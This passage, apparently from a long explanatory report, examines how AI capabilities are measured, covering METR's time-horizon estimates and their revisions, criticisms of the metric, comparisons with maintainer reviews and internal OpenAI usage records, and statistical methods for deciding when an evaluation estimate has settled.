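|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run figure stayed stable partly because both versions of that trend start from the same three points, for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest.

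The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies just inside the old interval. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it looks. The interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but 102 of the 228 tasks were unchanged and another 53 were revisions of old ones. Replacing only some of the tasks should normally move the estimate less.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better and accepts a slight change in what it is estimating. If the difficulty does differ, running the old suite more times would never have brought its estimate to 131 days.

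METR had also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, AISI's open-source framework. To measure the effect of that change alone, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks in both programs, no model's horizon differed between them by more than three minutes.

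METR therefore attributes most of the January changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. One GPT-4 result supports this, because the March 2023 version's horizon fell by 35% on the new tasks even though METR was still using Vivaria.

### Twelve hours, or seven, or five

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The calculation had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. More runs wouldn't have removed the error, because the calculation gives each task's success rate the same weight however many runs produced it.

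After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains how little room the suite had left to measure stronger models. METR estimated that 19 of the suite's software engineering tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

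A curve can only show where success drops to 50% if the model fails enough tasks beyond that point. Opus 4.6 failed few tasks, and none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the data put almost no upper limit on the model's time horizon. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon from the same runs while making other choices in the analysis:

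| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h |
| Use the same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only the private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Counting the short tasks as solved shortens the 50% horizon by three hours, even though it can only improve the model's record. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the best fit is a shallower curve with a longer 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

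The estimate also depends heavily on a few public tasks. Four or five tasks out of 228 account for most of a 40% difference in the estimate. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on five public tasks, four of which came from RE-Bench, and on one its success rate was 100%, up from 0%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

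Noise in the human times matters most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times in steps, watched the horizon rise, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR puts little weight on the exact result because it can't rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

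All these values lie within the published interval, though the lowest only just does. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, but an interval from five hours to 66 would contain almost any reasonable answer. The choice of steepness is the most informative one in the table. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, curves with a common steepness predicted best. This somewhat favors a horizon of about eight hours over the published 12.

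### Past the end of the suite

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The chart ended there, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it's not clear what counts as a very long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that many large software projects are partly like this. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failed test, but on a month-long project one programmer can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system. If most long projects can be divided this way, a model that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of any size, and its time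 horizon would have no obvious limit.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Cunningham, also at METR, has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. A task would then count as long only if adding people couldn't speed it up.

The meaning of a time horizon also depends on how much help the human worker gets. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or someone working entirely alone. None of its tasks had a model going back and forth with a person, so METR couldn't use its data to choose between these readings. Horizons this long need a better definition before more testing can help.

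In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as an optimistic figure. By early March, Cotra guessed that it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

METR released a harder suite on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, some requiring judgment. It also says that METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially. METR's own account is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

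The longer tasks let the suite measure longer time horizons, but they also change the mix of tasks, as the January update did, so comparing growth rates again depends on models measured on both suites. Paying several people to finish a task also costs more the longer the task is, so the upper end of the scale will probably rest largely on experts' estimates of how long tasks take.

### Is human time a good ruler?

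METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with 228 tasks and 26 models. They modeled difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve whose slope can change with task length. One of their two statistical models also used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI separately from its length.

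Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart. The flexible curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincided.

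This may help explain why the GPT-4 estimates fell so far in January. Those models had horizons of 3 to 9 minutes. In that range, success barely changes with task length, so a small change in the tasks can move the 50% point a long way. The trend since 2023 also starts with these models, so unstable estimates for them affect the recent doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs contained less information than METR's basic statistical model implies. If the runs were independent and the curve were right, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. After the first run or two, further attempts at the same task add little new information.

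*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, examines the human times METR uses for its tasks. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even if it comes from two people or from a guess. Accounting for the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

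If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor as well, and the ratio between any two models' horizons doesn't change. At 131 days per doubling, an error by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months, but it wouldn't change the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon on the new suite grew about 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks and its times for the short ones are right, the true growth was 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time is 18% longer. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, but couldn't test this without more data. Cunningham had raised a related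 concern inside METR. Since most of the longer tasks have no measured times, a consistent mistake in estimating them could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

It isn't even clear whether current horizon estimates are too high or too low. METR's correction for noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. But METR also leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long a task takes people. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR records four hours. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. That is a fair reason to give failed attempts less weight, but probably not to ignore them all.

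The 80% horizons are less certain. Most of the alternative curves that METR tried raised them, in some cases to double the published value. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If a model's published 80% horizon is half an hour, the true figure could then be anything from three minutes to an hour.

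### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

In *Against the METR graph*, the harshest published criticism, Witkin finds it hard to say what we can learn from the chart about anything of substance. Witkin's first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores them, no other agents are involved, few limit resources as a real job would, and very few penalize mistakes. METR's 2025 paper listed these differences itself and rated its tasks for "messiness", or how far they shared the awkward features of real work. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

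That is a strong point as a description of AI's ability at the time. But the figure includes no models from after early 2025, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 or Opus 4.6 would do on the same tasks.

Witkin's other main objection is that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. shash42 (2025), in *how to game the metr plot*, adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, which contained the horizons of the leading 2025 models. Since METR had published the topic of each task, a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

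METR responded to such criticisms in January 2026, without naming Witkin, and conceded several points. It agreed that people overstate the precision of its numbers, and said it had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. It also said top engineers would be faster than the people it hired, who were skilled professionals but mostly not at that level. It accepted that its choice of tasks might be biased, since it mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Developers can also train on any task a computer can grade, so METR finds it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance.

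METR's defence is that its main result was always the rate of growth over several years, not the horizon of any one model. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even human completion times that are wrong by a factor of two or three change the trend little, provided METR uses the same conventions throughout.

This largely answers the objection about the human sample, as ErnestScribbler's calculations later confirmed. It answers the objection about realism less well, because METR's data would show steady growth on clean, gradable tasks whether or not models were improving as fast at messy ones. METR did find similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons varied widely in length. They were about the same in mathematics, and 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. So a statement like "this model has a 12-hour horizon" is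 incomplete without the type of task.

### How fast horizons grow

The longer a trend is, the less an error at one end affects its estimated growth rate. From 2019 to 2025, the leading time horizon doubled about 12 times. If the last estimate is too high by a factor of two, the horizon doubled about 11 times, and the doubling time is about 9% longer.

The same error makes growth rates measured over a few months unreliable. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12. Those estimates imply a doubling every two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 6 hours, which is still inside its confidence interval, the doubling time was about nine months. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

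For tasks like METR's, the long-run doubling time of six to seven months is therefore about as settled as anything in this field. There is also fairly good evidence that growth has been faster since 2023, because both task suites show it. The size of the speedup is still uncertain, since changing only some of the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

The difference in doubling time affects when models are projected to reach a time horizon of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they would reach it in 2.7 years if horizons double every 196 days, 1.8 years if every 131 days, and 1.2 years if every 89 days. METR's original extrapolation gave 2030.

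All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that past growth was exponential, but they see no reason to expect the relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans to stay the same for longer tasks. The scale could have another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement, or a steep one, where they would seem to stall. Moss finds that METR's data can't distinguish between different growth curves. As an example of what depends on the curve, METR cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Varying that parameter within a reasonable range moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

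## Checking estimates against work outside the test

METR's long-run doubling time describes only tasks that a computer can grade. To learn whether an estimate holds for other work, evaluators can compare predicted with actual success on new real-world tasks, ask experts to review output that passed automatic tests, run experiments with people at work, or study records of how people use the models.

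These checks concern two kinds of validity. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts results that were not used to calculate it. Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, which is hard to judge when the test's builders haven't clearly defined that concept. *Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean and colleagues, found that this problem is common. "Software engineering ability", for instance, could mean writing repairs that pass a set of tests, writing repairs that a project would accept, or saving a programmer's time. A model can be good at passing tests without saving programmers time.

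### Repairs that pass the tests

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of automatic scoring and human review. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, from three of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models and 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each repair.

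The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs. Lee writes that people may disagree about whether someone has done a job well, and METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After that correction, the automatic score was still an average of 24 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's published gaps imply that the models passed the automatic tests roughly 58% of the time on average, while the maintainers accepted about 23% of their repairs, or 33% after the correction.

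The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 repairs. The true acceptance rate for human repairs could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap at 16 to 29 points. METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at 16 points.

Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the problem or broke other code. In those cases the tests failed to measure even whether the software worked. Other rejected repairs worked but were badly written or didn't meet the project's standards, which the tests weren't designed to measure.

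METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' judgment, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The horizon estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data.

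It's much less clear whether the gap between the automatic score and the maintainers' acceptance rate is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The size of the gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest repairs, so we can't separate the effect of a strict reviewer from that of a demanding project.

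METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a repair after a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. All five models are at least a year old.

### Do developers finish sooner?

METR's 2025 productivity experiment came closer to measuring what an employer cares about. It timed experienced open-source developers on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

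The two results are easier to reconcile once the developer's own time is counted. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and instructing the model and checking its output takes c minutes. If the output is usable with probability p, and the developer otherwise starts again by hand, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p)T

AI saves time on average only if instructing the model and checking its output take less time than the developer would need to do the task alone, multiplied by the chance that the output is usable. For a one-hour task, that limit is 30 minutes if the output is usable half the time and 15 minutes if it is usable a quarter of the time. METR thinks the gap between what automatic tests pass and what maintainers accept explains a small part of the slowdown.

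By February 2026, the follow-up experiment suggested the opposite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but it calls the experiment's method unreliable. Some developers had declined to take part, or had kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the raw data suggested.

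Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, AI saves 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds from the experiment half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving will be about 17%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 17%.

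Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task misleading. For example, three 90-minute tasks take four and a half hours by hand. If agents work on all three at once and finish after two hours, each task has taken 33% longer, but the developer has saved two and a half hours. METR is changing the design and exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

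### Tasks that need judgment

METR acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Witkin, that automatic grading restricts the format of solutions, which tends to reduce the need for value judgments. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers some work where judgment matters more.

Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements could be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. METR's description is more informative because it captures an improvement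 that a count of useful designs would miss.

These results don't provide a growth rate comparable to the one for software tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Adding more such tasks would require more grading by experts, who may disagree.

### Records from inside OpenAI

A company whose staff use agents all day has far more real tasks to study than any experiment provides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from OpenAI's researchers. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

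OpenAI updated the analysis in November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Comparing these rates with METR's curve gives a rough test of predictive validity. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon. For a model with that horizon, the curve predicts about 78% success on tasks in the shorter band and 66% in the longer one. OpenAI's agents did much worse in October, although they presumably ran on newer models.

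The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write software for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports a 35% success rate for requests to launch training runs. It also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

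Such changes can raise or lower the success rate. Researchers may learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, which raises the rate without any improvement in the model. They may also trust a better model with harder work. Suppose a model completes 90% of routine tasks and 30% of unusual ones, and 70% of the tasks it receives are routine. Its overall rate is 72%. A better model completes 95% and 45%, but only 40% of the tasks it receives are routine. Its overall rate is 65%, lower than the old model's, although it is better at both kinds of task. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so some of this shift toward harder work has probably happened.

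The estimate depends just as much on how success is defined. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, counting assisted successes as well would raise the 35% success rate to more than 70%. The higher figure may be fine for a researcher who is at the keyboard anyway and can step in, but someone who wants to leave an agent working overnight will care about the lower one.

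A model that rarely succeeds unaided can still be useful. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) uses these records to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Naam compares these lengths with 80% time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. The extrapolated horizon is almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times Naam's estimate, and for Google it is 41 times the estimate. Naam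 concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about current capabilities, and that the gap is growing.

The nine-hour figure, however, comes from extending a past relationship between the index and METR's horizons to newer models, not from a benchmark result. On the METR chart that Naam shows, the longest 80% horizon is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but this comparison also involves models from different companies and dates.

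METR's task times come mostly from skilled people who are new to the problem, and someone who knows the field or codebase can be much faster. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and points out that the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are larger. If the full factor of ten applied, gaps of 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold would remain, or about two doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, that is seven to nine months of progress.

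The scoring standard could account for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times as long when automatic tests scored its work as when maintainers did. A tenfold difference in human times and a sixfold difference in standards would together produce a 60-fold gap, more than Naam found. A gap this large could therefore appear even if METR had measured success on its own tasks perfectly. The calculation doesn't explain the gap, though, because these factors come from other models and other work, and OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer.

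Results also depend on how precisely people specify the work. Cotra thought in early March that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks, when METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours. Requests between colleagues often leave out things that both people know but an agent may not. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on everyday requests of four to eight hours if most of those requests are less well defined.

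### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% task length rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Google published data for only one period, so this part of the argument depends on OpenAI's data.

It also depends on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates for the two longer bands, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these approximate horizons:

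| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's estimates of 131 and 196 days. The 80% horizon hardly moved, although both rows come from the same four percentages. Success rose more on the longer tasks, relative to where it started, which made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 80% only at much shorter task lengths.

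The 80% row is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because neither band had a success rate near 80%. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes rather than 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about six minutes. Naam used OpenAI's fuller monthly series, so the slow growth at 80% may well be real. But it would describe how dependable agents are on short tasks and wouldn't show that progress on long ones had slowed.

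Naam is right that a manager who reads a benchmark horizon as the length of task to delegate without supervision will be disappointed. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself reported worse results on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. But usage records alone don't support the stronger claim that the charts are wrong about what models can do. The benchmarks and the usage records differ in their tasks, human times, instructions and definitions of success, and any of these differences could produce a gap.

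### Finding the cause of a gap

METR's maintainer study is easier to interpret because a computer and people judged the same repairs, so the difference in results had to come from how each judged them. A company could extend this method by randomly selecting tasks from all its staff's work, before anyone decides which ones suit an agent. Agents would attempt every selected task, and the people who requested the work would judge the results without knowing who had done it.

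Running automatic tests on the same output would then measure the effect of the scoring standard. Having agents repeat some of the tasks with fuller instructions would measure how much the instructions matter, and timing employees and outside contractors on a sample of tasks would measure how much their times differ. If the benchmark still predicted far too much success after adjusting for these effects, the most likely explanation would be that its tasks are easier for models than real work of the same length.

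## Deciding whether an estimate has settled

Evaluators rarely need a model's exact success rate. A company might let an agent handle refund requests if it gets at least 70% of them right. An estimate of 85%, give or take 8 points, is enough to make that decision, but 71%, give or take 2 points, isn't, because the true rate could still be below 70%. The evaluator should therefore choose what to measure, the threshold and a tolerance before testing starts.

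The tolerance matters because some differences are too small for a test to resolve. If the agent's true rate is 69%, it takes about 8,200 independently drawn tasks to narrow the 95% interval to 1 point on either side. If the company can accept a wrong decision whenever the true rate is within 5 points of the threshold, about 330 tasks are enough. Even then, the test may be inconclusive. OpenAI's first evaluations of Astra, for example, couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

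The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice. Evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even draft the results report, before they start working on the model. The network also suggests using 70 to 80% of a benchmark's tasks to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the other 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 tasks for the final score, so a score near 50% would have a 95% interval of plus or minus 8 to 10 points. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator who needs a narrower interval would have to tune on fewer tasks.

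### Looking too often

A running average moves less as more tasks are added, whether or not it is close to the true value. After 900 tasks, a model could score 10 points lower on the next 100 and its average would fall by only 1 point.

The same arithmetic can make a few repeats look sufficient. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe hacking tests by several government institutes, with ten attempts per task. They concluded that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But if the attempts are independent, five of them cut the error from run-to-run variation by 55% compared with a single attempt, and ten cut it by 68%. Error that shrinks at this rate always seems to level off early, so the pattern doesn't show that five attempts is a meaningful threshold.

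Testing for significance after every batch and stopping at the first positive result is worse. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper on medical trials, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good and the researchers test at the 5% level after each equal batch of patients:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
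| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Each time researchers check the results, they may see a striking one by chance, and they stop when they do. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. Leaderboards have the same problem, with more models to compare. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30 to 51% of the simulated evaluations.

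An evaluator who knows in advance how many times they will check the results can divide the allowed chance of error among the checks. With five checks, using a 99% interval at each one keeps the overall chance of an error to about 5%. This makes each interval only modestly wider. On 500 tasks with a score near 50%, a 99% interval extends 5.8 points on either side, compared with 4.4 for a 95% interval.

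### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Evaluators often don't know in advance how many times they will check the results, because the budget changes or a result seems worth pursuing. A confidence sequence allows for this by giving a series of intervals, one after each new result, built so that in 95% of evaluations every interval contains the true value. Evaluators can then check at any time and stop for any reason based on the results so far.

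The simplest version spreads the error allowance over every possible look. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, spends 6δ/(π²n²) of a total allowance δ at step n. These shares add up to δ over an endless series. The interval after n results is the average plus or minus

√(log(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n)

where δₙ is the share spent at that step. With a 5% allowance, this gives 12.9 points on either side after 500 tasks, about three times the width of the ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's 4.4 points would take about 5,500 tasks.

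Khosravi and Huo use a more efficient method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every task that model A will outscore model B, staking a quarter of the money each time. The money grows by a quarter if only A solves the task, shrinks by a quarter if only B does, and stays the same if they tie. When A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that A is better, however often anyone checks the total. If A alone solves 40 tasks and B alone solves 20, the gambler ends up with about 24 units.

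The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, so Khosravi and Huo average over five gamblers with different stakes. To rank many models, they start with every possible ordering, including ties (545,835 orderings for eight models). They discard an ordering once the average winnings from the bets that should fail if that ordering is correct reach 20. The leaderboard shows only the rankings that all the remaining orderings share, and an evaluator can stop running a model once its place in the top three, for example, is certain. On a fixed benchmark, the guarantee holds only if the evaluator runs the tasks in random order.

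Two other 2026 papers also apply these methods to AI evaluation. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses predictions learned from earlier data to choose the next question, and lets the evaluator stop once the estimate is accurate enough. *CELEUS* combines a similar idea with betting and reached its target precision with 54 to 62% fewer evaluated tasks than the comparison methods.

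*CELEUS* also widens its intervals because the pool of tasks is only a sample of a wider population. With a pool of 500 tasks and half of a 5% error allowance assigned to this sampling error, the method adds 6.6 points on either side, no matter how much of the pool the evaluator has run. No confidence sequence corrects bias, so with a contaminated test the interval would be statistically valid at every look but would estimate the wrong value.

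### What each check can find

Finding bias requires changing something about the test and seeing whether the result holds:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two random halves of the tasks | Sampling error | Anything both halves share, including leaked tasks and a lenient grader |
| Repeat the same test later | Changes in the model, its hosting or the test software | Faults that were there both times |
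| Use new tasks of the same kind | Contamination, and luck in picking the best version | Practice on the test's format |
| Change the prompt, scaffold or provider | Dependence on one setup | Faults in the tasks or grading |
| Have another team build its own version | Software faults and undocumented choices | Errors in whatever the teams share |
| Predict results held back from the analysis | A wrong account of what makes tasks hard | Differences between the test and real work, unless the held-back results come from real work |

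Comparing scores on two halves of the tasks is the least informative check, because it only estimates the sampling error that a confidence interval already covers. The difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the full score, so if the full score has a standard error of 2.5 points, a 5-point gap between the halves is ordinary. Related tasks should go into the same half, or the halves will agree too closely.

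It's easy to pass the other checks by testing too little. Suppose a model scores about 50% on 400 old tasks, and an evaluator tries 100 new ones to look for contamination. The 95% interval for the difference extends 11 points on either side, so a 10-point drop would not be statistically significant, and the evaluator might report that the score had held up. An estimate should pass only if the whole interval for the difference lies within the tolerance.

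New tasks are the hardest of these to supply because somebody has to write them and keep them secret. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST has launched a programme to do this centrally and test models on data they can't have seen. It will start with models that handle images as well as text.

### When another team repeats the test

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually direct comparison of evaluations by government institutes in Singapore and South Korea. Each institute gave the same three unnamed models the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios, in which the models had to complete each task without exposing sensitive information. Both institutes used the same scoring criteria, and the same fourth model to play the user and grade the results. But each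 built its own test software, with different limits on run length and different ways for the agent to talk to the user. Korea also connected some tools to live services, while Singapore simulated those tools.

Each model made ten attempts at every scenario. These are the shares of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
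|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within 5 points, and the sixth differs by 23. On correctness alone, Model B had the most fully correct runs on Singapore's scenarios when Singapore tested it, and the fewest when Korea did. More runs at either institute would have made that institute's figure more precise but would not have revealed the disagreement. Several parts of the software differed, so the results don't show which difference caused the disagreement.

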